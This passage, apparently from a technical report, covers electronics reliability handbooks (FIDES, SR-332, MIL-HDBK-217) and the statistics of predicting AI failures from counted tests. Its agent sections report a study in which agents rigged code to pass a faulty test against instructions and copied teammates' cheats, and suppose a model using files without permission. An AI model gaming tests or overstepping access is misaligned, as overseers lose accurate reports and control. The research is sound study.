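To calculate the physical term, the analyst divides the product's life into phases, such as flight, taxiing and parking. In each phase, every stress has its own acceleration factor. In simplified form,

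$$\lambda_{\text{Physical}} = \sum_{i}\frac{t_i}{T}\left(\sum_j \lambda_{0j}\,\Pi_{ij}\right)\Pi_{\text{induced},i}$$

where $t_i/T$ is the share of time in phase $i$, $\lambda_{0j}$ is the basic rate for stress $j$, and the last factor allows for accidental overstress. Suppose the stress factors for a part add up to 5 in flight and 0.2 on the ground, and the aircraft flies 10 percent of the time. The weighted sum is 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.68, and flight accounts for about three-quarters of it. MIL-HDBK-217 would use one environment factor for the whole life.

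The other two factors depend on grades between 0 and 1. Gaonkar gives the formulas from the 2009 edition:

$$\Pi_{PM} = e^{1.39(1-g)-0.69}, \qquad \Pi_{\text{Process}} = e^{2.079(1-p)}$$

The part grade $g$ reflects the manufacturer's quality assurance, the tests on the component and the buyer's experience with the supplier. $\Pi_{PM}$ runs from 0.5 for the best parts to 2 for the worst. The process grade $p$ comes from an audit of the company that designs, builds and supports the product, and $\Pi_{\text{Process}}$ runs from 1 to 8. The French defense procurement agency, DGA (2016), says the audit has about 250 questions and justifies it by attributing about 70 percent of the root causes of failure to processes.

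#### A crystal and a fuse

The Aerospace Corporation used FIDES for a quartz crystal and a fuse on its card because it considered the MIL-HDBK-217 models for those parts outdated.

| | Crystal | Fuse |
|---|---|---|
| Basic rate (FIT) | 0.790 | 0.500 |
| Heat and electrical load | 0.800 | 0.026 |
| Temperature cycling | 0.042 | 0.036 |
| Mechanical stress | 0.150 | 0.060 |
| Humidity | 0 | 0 |
| Physical term (FIT) | 0.784 | 0.061 |
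| Part-quality factor | 1.005 | 1.005 |
| Process factor | 4 | 4 |
| FIDES prediction (FIT) | 3.15 | 0.246 |
| MIL-HDBK-217 prediction (FIT) | 13.5 | 9.0 |

The 13.5 FIT for the crystal includes a VITA correction. VITA has no correction for fuses, so the 9.0 FIT for the fuse is the original handbook figure, more than 36 times the FIDES figure.

The default process factor of 4 corresponds to a company that earns a third of the marks in the audit. A perfect score would lower the crystal's rate to 0.79 FIT and a disastrous one would raise it to 6.3 FIT, without any change to the crystal. Multiplying the physical term by this factor also implies that design and manufacturing mistakes become rarer when a part runs cooler, which is implausible for mistakes such as wiring errors.

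The guidelines contain no failure counts for either part, so the lower figures are not necessarily more accurate. A record of a billion device-hours would be enough to choose between the two predictions for the crystal, which are about 3 failures and 13 or 14 failures over that time.

FIDES needs more information than the older handbooks do. The Aerospace Corporation considered it for the card's USB bridge chip, but found that the inputs could be hard to obtain.

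The current edition, FIDES 2022, came out in English in July 2023. *FIDES 2022 French Guide Release And now English (19/07/2023)*, a post by tourtelier_d on the project's website, lists changes including formulas that work for missions of any length instead of a standard year, and advice on building a mission profile.

Siemens has a simpler handbook, SN 29500, which The Aerospace Corporation treats as equivalent to the international standard IEC 61709, published in its third edition in 2017. Pandian and colleagues date the last update of SN 29500 to 2013. The handbook's temperature factor is a weighted sum of two Arrhenius terms with different activation energies, so it can represent a part with two failure mechanisms that respond differently to heat.

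### What IEEE 1413 asks

The engineering society IEEE tried instead to make predictions easier to judge. The first edition of its standard, IEEE (1998), was meant to provide an approach to prediction that emphasized physics of failure. The 2010 edition no longer assessed methods, but required the analyst to identify the product, the intended use of the prediction, the method, the inputs, the uncertainties and limitations, and the statistical confidence. It became inactive in March 2021, and its replacement, IEEE (2026), was published on 10 June 2026 and still recommends no method.

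Peter and colleagues, in the appendix published by the National Academies, apply a list of questions adapted from the guide to the standard:

| Does the method… | MIL-HDBK-217F | SR-332 | 217Plus | PRISM | FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| identify the sources behind it? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| identify its assumptions? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| identify sources of uncertainty? | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
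| identify the limits of its results? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| identify failure modes? | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| identify failure mechanisms? | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| give confidence levels? | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| cover conditions over the whole life cycle? | No | Normal use only | No | No | Yes |
| account for materials, geometry and architecture? | No | No | No | No | Where relevant |
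| account for part quality? | By screening level | Four levels | By process grade | By process grade | Yes |
| let users add their own data? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

FIDES does best, lacking only confidence levels. But the answers depend heavily on who gives them. Pandian and colleagues reprint an earlier IEEE assessment in which MIL-HDBK-217 gets only one yes, for stating its limits, and SR-332 gets three. A newer edition might explain the improvement in SR-332, but the MIL-HDBK-217 models did not change between the two assessments. Diganta Das, who chairs the IEEE working group, co-authored both papers.

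The questions help a buyer spot an MTBF stated without a method. They do not test accuracy, so an analyst could answer them all and still be wrong by a factor of ten.

### Hybrids, or the old method with more factors

Critics at the University of Maryland regard all these handbooks as MIL-HDBK-217's "progeny". Pandian and colleagues argue that the handbooks share its principle of fitting curves to field failures. Peter and colleagues accept that 217Plus's additive terms curb the extreme values, but say that nobody has shown the results to be more accurate. They add that the terms do not cover common-cause failures, and that a Bayesian update condensed into one constant rate has the same weakness as the rate it replaced. Gaonkar finds that two analysts can get different FIDES predictions for the same product because several inputs are subjective. *Assessment of the FIDES Guide 2022 Electrical,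 Electronic, and Electromechanical Reliability Prediction* (Gaonkar, Patil and colleagues, 2023) extends the group's criticism to the current edition.

The developers of FIDES describe it as based on physics of failure and supported by test data, field returns and existing models. Nicholls makes the more modest claim that 217Plus separates classes of failure mechanism, allows for improvements in technology and lets users correct the prediction from experience.

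The Maryland group has described FIDES inconsistently. The 2015 table lists it as accounting for materials and geometry where relevant, but Gaonkar's thesis and the 2023 paper say that it omits them. Pecht and Das worked on all three.

SR-332 keeps the old method but adds a sound way of correcting it, which may be the most valuable improvement for a company with plenty of field data. 217Plus goes further by separating the causes of failure, but its process grades can outweigh all the part-specific factors in the prediction. FIDES has the best claim to be a hybrid, because a designer can see which stress in which phase of use contributes most to a part's failure rate. It is still not a physics-of-failure method, since the result is a constant rate and not a time to failure. Gaonkar notes that FIDES users are supposed to make sure their components will not wear out during the product's life,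 but the standard includes no way to check this. To check, they still need a model of the failure mechanism, such as solder fatigue or electromigration.

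## What handbook predictions are used for, and whether they are fit for it

Defenders of MIL-HDBK-217 respond to the field comparisons by saying that the handbook was never meant to forecast field failures. Morris (1990), in *Use and Application of MIL-HDBK-217*, set out to correct misconceptions about it. Peter and colleagues quote Morris as writing in the same year that the handbook "is not intended to predict field reliability" and is not very good at doing so in absolute terms. If that is right, a prediction could be wrong by a factor of four and still be useful for some decisions.

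### The defenders' case

The Department of Defense wrote in the 1991 edition that the handbook estimates *inherent reliability*, the reliability of a mature design, and gives a common basis for comparing competing designs. It warned readers never to treat a prediction as the reliability users will measure, which also depends on how people operate and maintain the equipment and on what they count as a failure. The Department published this warning before the Army published its radio results, so it was not a response to them.

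A handbook prediction also takes little work, since an analyst needs only a parts list and some tables, and two analysts who agree on the inputs will get the same answer. *The Merits and Limitations of Reliability Predictions* (Economou, 2004) defines the value of a prediction as its benefit minus its cost and argues that this value changes as a product develops. The value of a handbook prediction peaks while the design exists only on paper, because there is nothing to test, and falls quickly once engineers have prototypes.

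Economou, who worked at the network equipment maker Brocade, also rated several methods for different tasks:

| Task | Handbook prediction | Simulation and physics of failure | Statistical analysis of life data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing competing products | Well suited, low cost | Possible with limitations, high cost | Well suited, medium cost |
| Predicting downtime | Well suited, low cost | Suited only in certain cases | Well suited, low cost |
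| Planning warranties and spares | Possible with limitations, low cost | Suited only in certain cases | Well suited, low cost |
| Predicting failures over the whole life cycle | Not well suited | Suited only in certain cases | Well suited, medium cost |
| Confidence in the result | Low | Medium | Medium |

These ratings are one engineer's judgment, not measurements. Life-data analysis looks best, but it requires some data from tests of the actual product, so a company can't use it when preparing a bid.

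A common handbook also makes bids easier to compare, because if each bidder chose its own, the differences between their predictions would come mostly from the handbooks. Electronics Cooling reports that predictions for one board with 70 memory chips ranged from 700 to 4,240,460 FIT, depending on the handbook. These figures correspond to MTBFs of 163 years and less than ten days, so at least one of the handbooks must have been wrong by a factor of 78 or more.

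The Department of Defense went too far, however, when it wrote that none of the uses it listed requires a prediction to match field results. One of those uses is to judge whether reported failures of a component indicate a problem. Suppose the handbook predicts 20 failures a year for a component, but a sound batch would have only 5. If 15 fail, the owner may see no problem because the count is below the prediction, although it is three times what a sound batch would have. Another listed use is deciding whether a system needs a backup, which depends on how likely the system is to fail, not only on which design is better.

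### Comparing versions of one design

A designer who compares two versions of a circuit needs only to know which will fail less often. Suppose that version A has a true failure rate of $c_A + u_A$, where $c_A$ comes from causes that the handbook covers and $u_A$ from causes that it leaves out, and likewise for version B. The true difference is

$$\lambda_A - \lambda_B = (c_A - c_B) + (u_A - u_B)$$

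If the handbook overstates the failure rates from covered causes, $c_A$ and $c_B$, by the same factor $k$ in both versions, the predicted difference is $k(c_A - c_B)$. This difference has the right sign whenever the omitted causes are the same in both versions. For example, a handbook that overstates failure rates fourfold might predict 4,000 FIT for one version and 3,000 for the other when the true figures are 1,000 and 750. The designer would still choose the better version and correctly predict a 25% reduction in failure rate.

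This is a good defense for small changes, such as removing a few parts or lowering the voltage on a capacitor. It is much weaker when the versions use different kinds of parts, because the handbook's errors may differ between them. The USB bridge on the satellite card had a handbook rate of about 4,800 FIT and a vendor rate of 31 FIT. If a designer replaced it with ten older chips rated at 200 FIT each, the predicted failure rate would fall by more than half. Even if those chips were ten times better than their handbook rate, their combined failure rate would be about six times the vendor's figure for the bridge.

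Economou suggests that predictions are more accurate for systems with many parts because errors average out. This is true of independent errors. If 100 parts have equal failure rates, each with an independent error of 100 percent, the error in the total is only about 10 percent. An error that all the parts share, such as an outdated quality factor, doesn't shrink. But it cancels out in a comparison between two versions of a system that both contain it, so the comparison can be sound even when the totals are badly wrong.

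### The preference for lower temperatures

Critics' main example of bad design advice from the handbook is its emphasis on steady temperature. Its part formulas use a steady temperature, so an analyst can always lower the predicted failure rate by cooling the equipment. According to Peter and colleagues, this leads designers to treat steady temperature as the main stress they can reduce, but when equipment stays well within its temperature limits, its reliability is often more sensitive to repeated heating and cooling.

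Suppose one cooling system keeps a board between 50 and 60°C, while another switches on and off, so that the board cycles just as often but between 20 and 60°C. The average temperatures are 55 and 40°C. With the ceramic capacitor's activation energy of 0.35 eV, the second system lowers the predicted failure rate by about 45 percent. But with the lead-free solder constants, a 40-degree swing uses up solder life 39 times as fast as a 10-degree swing, so joints that would have lasted 400 years would last about ten. In the equation above, the omitted term $u$ has changed in the opposite direction to $c$, and by much more.

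The military's handbook on cooling, MIL-HDBK-251, reinforced this preference. An extract on GlobalSpec cites MIL-HDBK-217 to show how strongly failure rates vary with temperature, and reports that some authorities considered poor cooling the main cause of unreliable military electronics. Electronics Cooling's *Use of thermal analysis information in avionics equipment development* (1999) describes the aircraft industry's acceptance of heavy, complex cooling systems as a sign of the importance it attached to lower temperatures.

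Electronics Cooling reports that reliability targets based on MIL-HDBK-217 initially led designers to limit chip temperatures to 60°C in the F-22 fighter and 65°C in the Comanche helicopter. At one time, the Comanche's limit required cooling as low as −40°C at the rails that held the electronics. Engineers knew that the resulting temperature cycles caused standing water and new kinds of failure. Both programs later made slight changes but could not recover the cost of the delays. Boeing said that the supposed link between chip temperature and reliability "lacks solid foundational data".

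These cases show that the handbook influenced expensive decisions, but Electronics Cooling gives no failure rates for warmer and cooler versions of the same equipment, so it is unclear how much reliability the programs lost. Steady heat contributes to some failure mechanisms, including electromigration, so the reasonable objection is that designers gave it too much weight. Pecht co-authored much of the research behind the argument.

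The handbook has also changed since critics first made the argument. Peter and colleagues reprint the claim, from a 1993 comparison, that its models cannot accept a temperature change as an input. In 1995, the Department of Defense issued Notice 2, which added a model for surface-mounted solder joints that uses the temperature swing and the number of cycles. The objection still applies to the formulas for the parts themselves.

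### Comparing bidders

A buyer choosing between suppliers needs the predictions to rank the products correctly. Predictions for different companies' products share fewer errors than predictions for two versions of one design, since each company has its own designers, factories and software.

The Army's nine radios give a rough idea of how far apart two predictions have to be before the difference means much. On average the predictions were too high, but that alone would not affect the ranking. What matters is the spread around the average error, and the natural logarithms of the nine errors have a standard deviation of 1.54, or a factor of about 4.7. The difference between two independent errors of this size has a standard deviation of $1.54\sqrt{2}$, or about 2.17. If the errors are roughly lognormal and unrelated to the predictions, the chance that the radio with the higher prediction is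 really better is

$$P = \Phi\left(\frac{\ln r}{2.17}\right)$$

where $r$ is the ratio of the two predicted MTBFs and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A radio with twice its rival's predicted MTBF has a 63 percent chance of being better. For 90 percent confidence, its prediction would have to be 16 times as high, whereas the highest of the nine predictions was less than four times the lowest.

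The sample is small, and predictions would probably rank mature products with similar designs more accurately. Still, a buyer should give little weight to a predicted advantage of 20 or 50 percent.

### Buying spares

Buying spares requires an absolute failure rate. Take vendor D's radio, which had a predicted MTBF of 2,000 hours and an observed MTBF of 624. If an army runs 100 of them for 1,000 hours each, the total is 100,000 hours:

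$$\frac{100{,}000}{2{,}000} = 50 \text{ repairs predicted}, \qquad \frac{100{,}000}{624} \approx 160 \text{ repairs needed}$$

A careful planner would buy more than 50 repair kits, because failures vary by chance. If the failure rate is constant and the true average is 50 failures, 62 kits give about a 95 percent chance of having enough. That margin covers a failure rate about a quarter higher than predicted, but vendor D's rate was more than three times the prediction. At that rate, the 62 kits would run out after each radio had worked for about 390 hours.

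A prediction can also lead the army to buy too many kits. For vendor F's radio, the prediction implies 43 repairs but the observed MTBF implies only 14, so the army would buy three times as many kits as it needed.

Planners can limit the damage by basing only their first order on the prediction. After 100 hours on each of vendor D's radios, they would expect five failures and see about 16. If the prediction were right, the chance of that many failures would be less than one in 10,000, so the planners could safely reject it. This works if new kits arrive within weeks, but it doesn't help much when a part takes a year to make or when the owner has to buy a lifetime supply before production ends.

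A company can also correct predictions using results from its earlier products. Economou describes a telecommunications product with a predicted failure rate of 5 percent and an observed average of about 2 percent over two years, and proposes dividing the prediction for the company's next product by 2.5. Economou reports that this technique has been 80 to 100 percent accurate. Jones and Hayes found that no standard correction worked for their six pieces of equipment, but these came from different manufacturers. Predictions for successive products from one company are more likely to share the same errors.

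Economou's factor does not cover all the demand for spares, however, because the field figures exclude customers' mistakes, occasional batches of defective parts and returned units in which nobody found a defect. An owner needs a replacement while a technician tests a returned unit, even if the unit turns out to work.

### Contracts and safety

A buyer who uses a prediction to check contract compliance needs a figure that the bidder cannot adjust. Space contracts often require a single probability of success at the end of a satellite's design life, according to the Aerospace Corporation's *Reliability Guidelines on Failure Rates* (Kosinski, Schow and colleagues, 2024). Companies commonly use MIL-HDBK-217 to show that they meet that probability, despite the Defense Department's instruction not to cite the handbook as a requirement.

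Suppose a box of commercial parts must have a 95 percent chance of surviving five years, and its handbook prediction is 5,000 FIT with a quality factor of 10. The predicted chance of survival is $e^{-0.219}$, or 80 percent, so the box fails. With a quality factor of 1, which the industry correction allows for commercial parts of known pedigree, the chance is 98 percent and the box passes. Cushing and colleagues, quoted by Peter and colleagues, complained that people often work backwards from the reliability goal in this way.

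A buyer can prevent some of this by specifying the handbook edition, the quality factors and the temperatures before anyone bids. But specifying the inputs doesn't make the prediction accurate. If the Army had required a predicted MTBF of 1,000 hours, eight of the nine radios would have passed, but four of those eight fell short of 1,000 hours in the test.

Safety calculations need an upper bound on the failure rate. If a safety function may fail at no more than 100 FIT and the handbook predicts 50, the engineer still needs to know how likely the true rate is to exceed 100. MIL-HDBK-217 does not provide that probability. Morris advised against attaching confidence intervals to its results, because the data were fragmentary and the compilers often had to interpolate or extrapolate.

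Telcordia SR-332 is more useful here because it gives upper 90 percent limits. Economou quotes its developers as expecting the limit for a whole unit to have at least 90 percent confidence, and perhaps 95. This is plausible because the parts are unlikely to all be at their upper limits at once, although an error that affects every part would weaken the argument. An engineer can use the limit in a safety calculation, but only for the hardware.

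### Which data to use first

The main advice to the US space industry in 2024 was to use a handbook only when better data are missing. Kosinski and colleagues recommend looking for failure rates in this order:

1. Flight data, if the part has enough hours in orbit to support a calculation. Hours at sea or in the air can also count as operational data.
2. Life tests on the ground by the vendor or an independent laboratory, if the tested part represents the one in the design.
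3. A handbook, with corrections where they exist.

Engineers can use data from similar parts, or expert judgment, before a contract award or when no handbook covers the technology. They should update the prediction as better data arrive, and they may change the order of preference among sources if another source is stronger for a particular part.

The order is sensible, but even the better sources have faults. Satellite operators don't report every failure, and telemetry often can't show which part failed. Some vendors publish only the last five years of test data, which can hide early failures. Kosinski and colleagues also warn that a vendor may have calculated its failure rate with MIL-HDBK-217, so an engineer who chooses the vendor's figure over the handbook's may unknowingly be using a handbook prediction.

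They still consider MIL-HDBK-217 useful for comparing alternative architectures early in a design, and for resistors and capacitors built to military specifications. They even list as an advantage that it helps compare options with different thermal and electrical stresses, which is close to the use that critics blame for the overcooled aircraft.

A British guide, the *Applied R&M Manual for Defence Systems*, ranks handbooks lower still. It puts test or field data from similar equipment first, engineering analysis, models of failure mechanisms or accelerated tests second, expert judgment based on comparable equipment third, and handbooks last. The manual rejects a single compulsory method because different situations call for different ones. It proposes a standard report in which analysts state their qualifications, justify their data and model, and preferably show that the prediction reflects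 real results.

Both documents are recommendations, and engineers have been slow to change their habits. In a 2008 survey by the Navy's Crane center, 80 percent of respondents still used MIL-HDBK-217. Army analysts quoted by Peter and colleagues wrote that developers use it because they know it well and can apply it to any system without further analysis or engineering expertise.

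## Predicting failures of learned systems from counted failures

No handbook lists failure rates for learned systems, but a developer can run such a system on thousands of tasks in a day and count how often it fails. The count predicts failures in later use only under four conditions:

- Everyone who grades the results applies the same definition of failure.
- The test tasks match the operational profile, the mix of tasks that users will bring.
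- The trials are independent, so one failure doesn't make another more likely.
- The system stays the same from the test until the end of the period that the prediction covers.

A laboratory that tests capacitors can usually meet all four, but developers of learned systems often can't. Even when they can, they need very large tests to observe rare failures.

### How many tasks a test needs

Developers can calculate the length of a test in the same way as for electronic parts, with tasks in place of device-hours. To show with 95 percent confidence that the system fails with a probability of no more than $p$ per task, they need $n$ independent tasks without a failure, where

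$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad n \approx \frac{\ln 20}{p} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

Ruling out a rate above one in a million takes about three million tasks without a failure. If one failure occurs, the requirement rises to about 4.7 million.

Someone also has to grade the results. At two minutes each, three million answers would take one person 100,000 hours, or about 50 working years. Automatic graders are faster, but a grader that detects only half the failures doubles the number of tasks needed.

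Similar tasks provide less information than independent ones. Suppose the developer writes 3,000 questions and rewords each one 1,000 times. If the correlation between results for versions of the same question is 0.1, the three million tasks are worth only about

$$\frac{3{,}000{,}000}{1 + 999 \times 0.1} \approx 30{,}000$$

independent ones, and a test without failures rules out only rates above roughly 1 in 10,000.

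### Why testing cannot demonstrate very low failure rates

Two papers from 1993 set out the limits of such tests for conventional software. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system that is allowed a failure probability of only $10^{-9}$ in a 10-hour mission. At that rate, its mean time to failure is about $10^{10}$ hours, so 10,000 copies running day and night would take 114 years on average to produce one failure. Butler and Finelli thought that testers could rarely afford more than ten copies. Developers can run thousands of copies of a language model, but even 10,000 would take too long to verify a failure rate this low.

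Programmers normally repair the faults they find, and *reliability growth models* extrapolate from the falling failure rate. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli analyzed, repairs reduced a program's failure probability from 0.98 per input to less than 0.001. If the trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

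Running three separately written versions of a program and taking a majority vote doesn't solve the problem either. If each version runs once a second and fails once in a million runs, the system's failure probability is about $10^{-8}$ per hour assuming the versions fail independently, but could be as high as 1 percent per hour without that assumption. Knight and Leveson tested 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found that versions failed on the same input far more often than independence would predict. Learned systems trained on similar data may also share errors.

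Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what an observer should believe after a system has run for $t_0$ hours without failing. For an observer who starts with no other information, the probability that it runs for another $t$ hours is

$$R(t) = \frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

The chance of another $t_0$ hours without failure is therefore 50 percent, and the chance of another $10t_0$ hours is 1 in 11. To expect a billion hours without failure, the observer must either watch for a billion hours or have strong evidence from other sources.

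A developer's record with earlier products provides only weak evidence. If all $n$ earlier products met the target, the same kind of calculation gives a probability of $(n+1)/(n+2)$ that the next one will too. After ten successes, the next product still has a 1 in 12 chance of falling short. Even this assumes that the new product is similar to the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing measure of similarity between programs.

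Both papers' arguments about test time depend only on counted failures, not on how the program works inside, so they apply equally to learned systems. They rule out using tests to demonstrate extremely low failure rates, but not to measure higher ones. Littlewood and Strigini accept that testing can often predict modest reliability accurately if the test cases represent actual use. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that the safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical tests at its strictest level, while recognizing how hard it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability with them.

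### Success rates on long tasks

AI agents fail often enough on long tasks for researchers to count the failures. The research organization METR compares agents by their *50 percent time horizon*, the length of task that an agent completes half the time. It measures length by how long a human takes. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human working time, which is also what the handbooks assume about electronic parts. If $T_{50}$ is the time horizon, the success rate on a task of length $t$ is

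$$S(t) = 2^{-t/T_{50}}$$

An agent with a 60-minute horizon would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks.

The supporting data came from METR's 170 tasks in software engineering, cybersecurity, machine learning and general reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data, had a 50 percent horizon of 59 minutes. Its 80 percent horizon was 15 minutes, while a constant failure rate predicts 19. Ord judged that the exponential curve fitted about as well overall as METR's own curve, which has one more parameter, but he did not test this formally.

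In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), Ord withdrew the hypothesis. Gus Hamilton had fitted Weibull distributions to METR's data and found shape parameters below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6. The failure rate therefore seemed to fall as a task went on. The difference is small near the horizon but large far from it, as this calculation for an agent with a 60-minute horizon shows:

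| | Constant rate | Weibull, shape 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Longest task with 99 percent success | 52 seconds | 3 seconds |
| Longest task with 80 percent success | 19 minutes | 9 minutes |
| Success rate on an eight-hour task | 0.4% | 9% |

METR's curve fits slightly better than the Weibull and gives a 99 percent horizon 20 times as long. Like the laws for oxide breakdown, the two curves agree over most of the data but differ in the range where engineers need predictions.

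Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, argues that Hamilton's curves don't show a falling failure rate within any single task. The pooled rate falls even if each task has its own constant rate, as it did for the air-conditioning systems that Proschan studied. Repeated runs can help separate the two explanations. With a constant rate $\lambda$, two runs of a task both succeed with probability $e^{-2\lambda t}$, which is also the chance of success in one run of a task twice as long. If the mix of difficulty is also the same at every length, the share of pairs in which both runs succeed should match the single-run success rate at twice the length. A match at more than twice the length would indicate a falling failure rate, and a match at less than twice the length would indicate a rising one.

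Zhao found no clear evidence of a falling failure rate for any model in METR's data. In the older of two data releases, the results suggested a rising rate for all five leading models. In the newer release, the same analysis suggested a rising rate for only three of five models, and another analysis that used only tasks with measured human times suggested it for none of ten. These results also assume that separate runs are independent, which cannot be confirmed from the data. An apparent rise could also mean that the difficulty of tasks for AI increases faster than the time humans need to complete them.

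The shape of the curve is therefore still uncertain. An analyst can predict how often an agent will finish tasks about as long as its time horizon if the tasks resemble METR's, which can be scored automatically and involve no other agents. The analyst cannot reliably say how short a task must be for the agent to succeed 99 percent of the time.

### Forecasting rare behaviors

A language model's output is partly random, so a developer can learn more from a test than the number of failures. The same question may produce a refusal on most attempts and a dangerous answer on a few. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the chance of the unwanted answer the question's *elicitation probability*. They estimate it for each question in a sample, either by asking repeatedly or by calculating how likely the model is to produce a particular text. They then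 extrapolate from the ten highest values to a larger number of questions.

If $Q(n)$ is the elicitation probability that one question in $n$ exceeds, they assume that for large $n$

$$-\ln Q(n) = C\,n^{-c}$$

where $C$ and $c$ are fitted constants. The form comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Suppose that one question in 100 has an elicitation probability above one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 1 in 10,000. The formula then predicts that one question in 100,000 will have a probability above 1 in 60. A developer who asked each of 1,000 questions once would probably see no dangerous answer and have no warning of this.

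Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at the AI company Anthropic, tested the method on Anthropic's Claude models with questions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 questions to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all their forecasts of this kind, 72 percent were that close. The method underestimated the risk 34 percent of the time, while a simpler method based on average behavior did so 72 percent of the time.

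A tenfold error is large, but a forecast made before the failure occurs can still be useful. However, the tests were easier than real use. Most measured the probability of one specific sentence, not of any harmful answer. The questions used to make and check the forecasts came from the same source, whereas real attackers change their questions when the first ones fail. The largest extrapolation was about a thousandfold, but public models receive billions of queries a day.

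*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) also uses extreme value theory to forecast the risk from unseen questions. Its data are 309 questions with 25 paraphrases each, split at random into 30 percent for making the forecast and 70 percent for checking it. If the split was by paraphrase, nearly every question in the check also had a paraphrase in the forecast sample, so the result would show little about new kinds of questions.

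### Driverless cars

Driverless taxis come closest to meeting all four conditions. A crash that injures someone or sets off an airbag is easy to recognize, and US regulators require companies to report it. Human crash records from the same areas provide a comparison. By the end of March 2026, Waymo had driven 220.6 million miles without a human driver in five US metropolitan areas.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Reduction |
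|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.71 | 3.91 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.30 | 1.68 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.23 | 94% |

The injury rate comes from about 157 crashes, so its random error is roughly 16 percent in either direction. The serious-injury rate comes from only about three crashes. Its 95 percent confidence interval, 0.003 to 0.04 per million miles, is wide but still far below the human rate.

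The reduction has also stayed about the same as the mileage has grown. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites a study by Kusano and colleagues that found 80 percent fewer injury crashes after 7.1 million miles. Waymo reports 82 percent fewer after more than 270 million miles, through June 2026. The early figure would have been a nearly correct prediction, even though Waymo expanded its service in the meantime.

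Waymo produced these comparisons itself, although its methods have passed peer review and other researchers can download the list of crashes. The human injury rate includes a correction for crashes not reported to the police. Without that correction, the reduction would be about 73 percent instead of 82.

The figures also apply only to similar driving. The reduction in injury crashes ranges from 62 percent in Los Angeles to 90 percent in San Francisco, and the human benchmark excludes freeways. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' objection that the cars use only urban roads mapped in advance. Deaths are harder to predict than injuries because they are rarer. If human drivers had one fatal crash in 100 million miles, Waymo would need to drive about 300 million miles without one to show with 95 percent confidence that its rate was lower.

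### New versions of a system

Waymo's crash reduction has stayed steady despite software updates, but a language model's behavior can change abruptly between versions. If a model takes files it has no permission to use in 40 percent of test scenarios and its successor does so in 4 percent, a prediction for the successor based on the older model's rate would be ten times too high.

The failure rate fell in this example, but the developer could not have predicted that from the older model's count. Littlewood and Strigini warned that only a long period of use without failures can show that a repair hasn't introduced a new fault. Retraining can change a model's behavior far more widely than a repair changes a conventional program, so the developer has good reason to start counting again. At 50,000 graded tasks a day, ruling out a rate above one in a million takes 60 days. If the developer releases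 a new version every two months, each version will be out of date by the time its test ends.

### Agents that copy each other

AI agents increasingly work in teams, where one agent's failure can cause other agents to fail. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so no correct program could pass it. The instructions told the agents not to tailor their code to the tests and to report any task they couldn't complete. Of the agents working alone, 7 percent cheated by making their code pass the faulty test, compared with 94 percent of those that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted.

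Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each with one planted cheater, and showed every agent the code of six neighbors. Of the agents with a cheating neighbor, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments with the shared record because, apart from the planted cheaters, Vaid didn't choose which agents had cheating neighbors. But together the results contradict the assumption of independent trials.

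The number of failures is much harder to predict when failures depend on each other. If 256 agents each had an independent 7 percent chance of cheating, 10 to 26 would cheat in about 95 percent of cases. When agents copy each other, one network may have almost no cheaters while another has dozens. This resembles a common-cause failure in hardware, except that the shared cause is another agent's behavior.

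The results also varied sharply with the operational profile. Agents cheated in 30 of 68 cases when they were told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, and in 4 of 68 when they were not told this. In the networks, cheating on the first problem reached 30 percent when honest agents stayed silent, but no agent cheated in 3,055 submissions on the second problem. Applying the $3/n$ formula to the second problem alone would give an upper limit of about 1 in 1,000, which is far too low for the first.

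These figures do not measure cheating rates in ordinary programming, because the problems were impossible to solve honestly and most agents used one model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Even so, testing agents one at a time could not have shown how GPT-5.6 Luna would behave in a team.

### Which failures counting can predict

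The usefulness of a count depends on $N$, the number of independent tasks that the developer can grade before the system or its use changes. Measuring a failure rate to within 20 percent takes about 100 failures, so the developer can measure rates this well only down to $100/N$. A test without failures can rule out rates down to $3/N$. With 100,000 tasks, these limits are 1 in 1,000 and about 1 in 33,000.

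Counting therefore works when failures are frequent and easy to recognize and the system's use is stable. Examples are injury crashes on familiar streets and failures on coding tasks close to an agent's time horizon. If a customer service system gets 1 in 200 refunds wrong, a check of 100,000 refunds will find about 500 errors, enough for the company to plan how many staff it needs to correct them.

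Counting cannot predict failures that graders mistake for successes, or failures that arise only in conditions missing from the test. For rare behaviors that someone has thought to test for, extrapolating as Jones and colleagues did can extend the range of prediction by a factor of 100 or more, though the predictions will probably be off by a factor of up to about ten. When agents work as a team, the developer has to count the whole team's failures, because multiplying the failure rates of agents tested alone could greatly underestimate the chance that they all fail together.

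## Predicting failures of learned systems from their mechanisms

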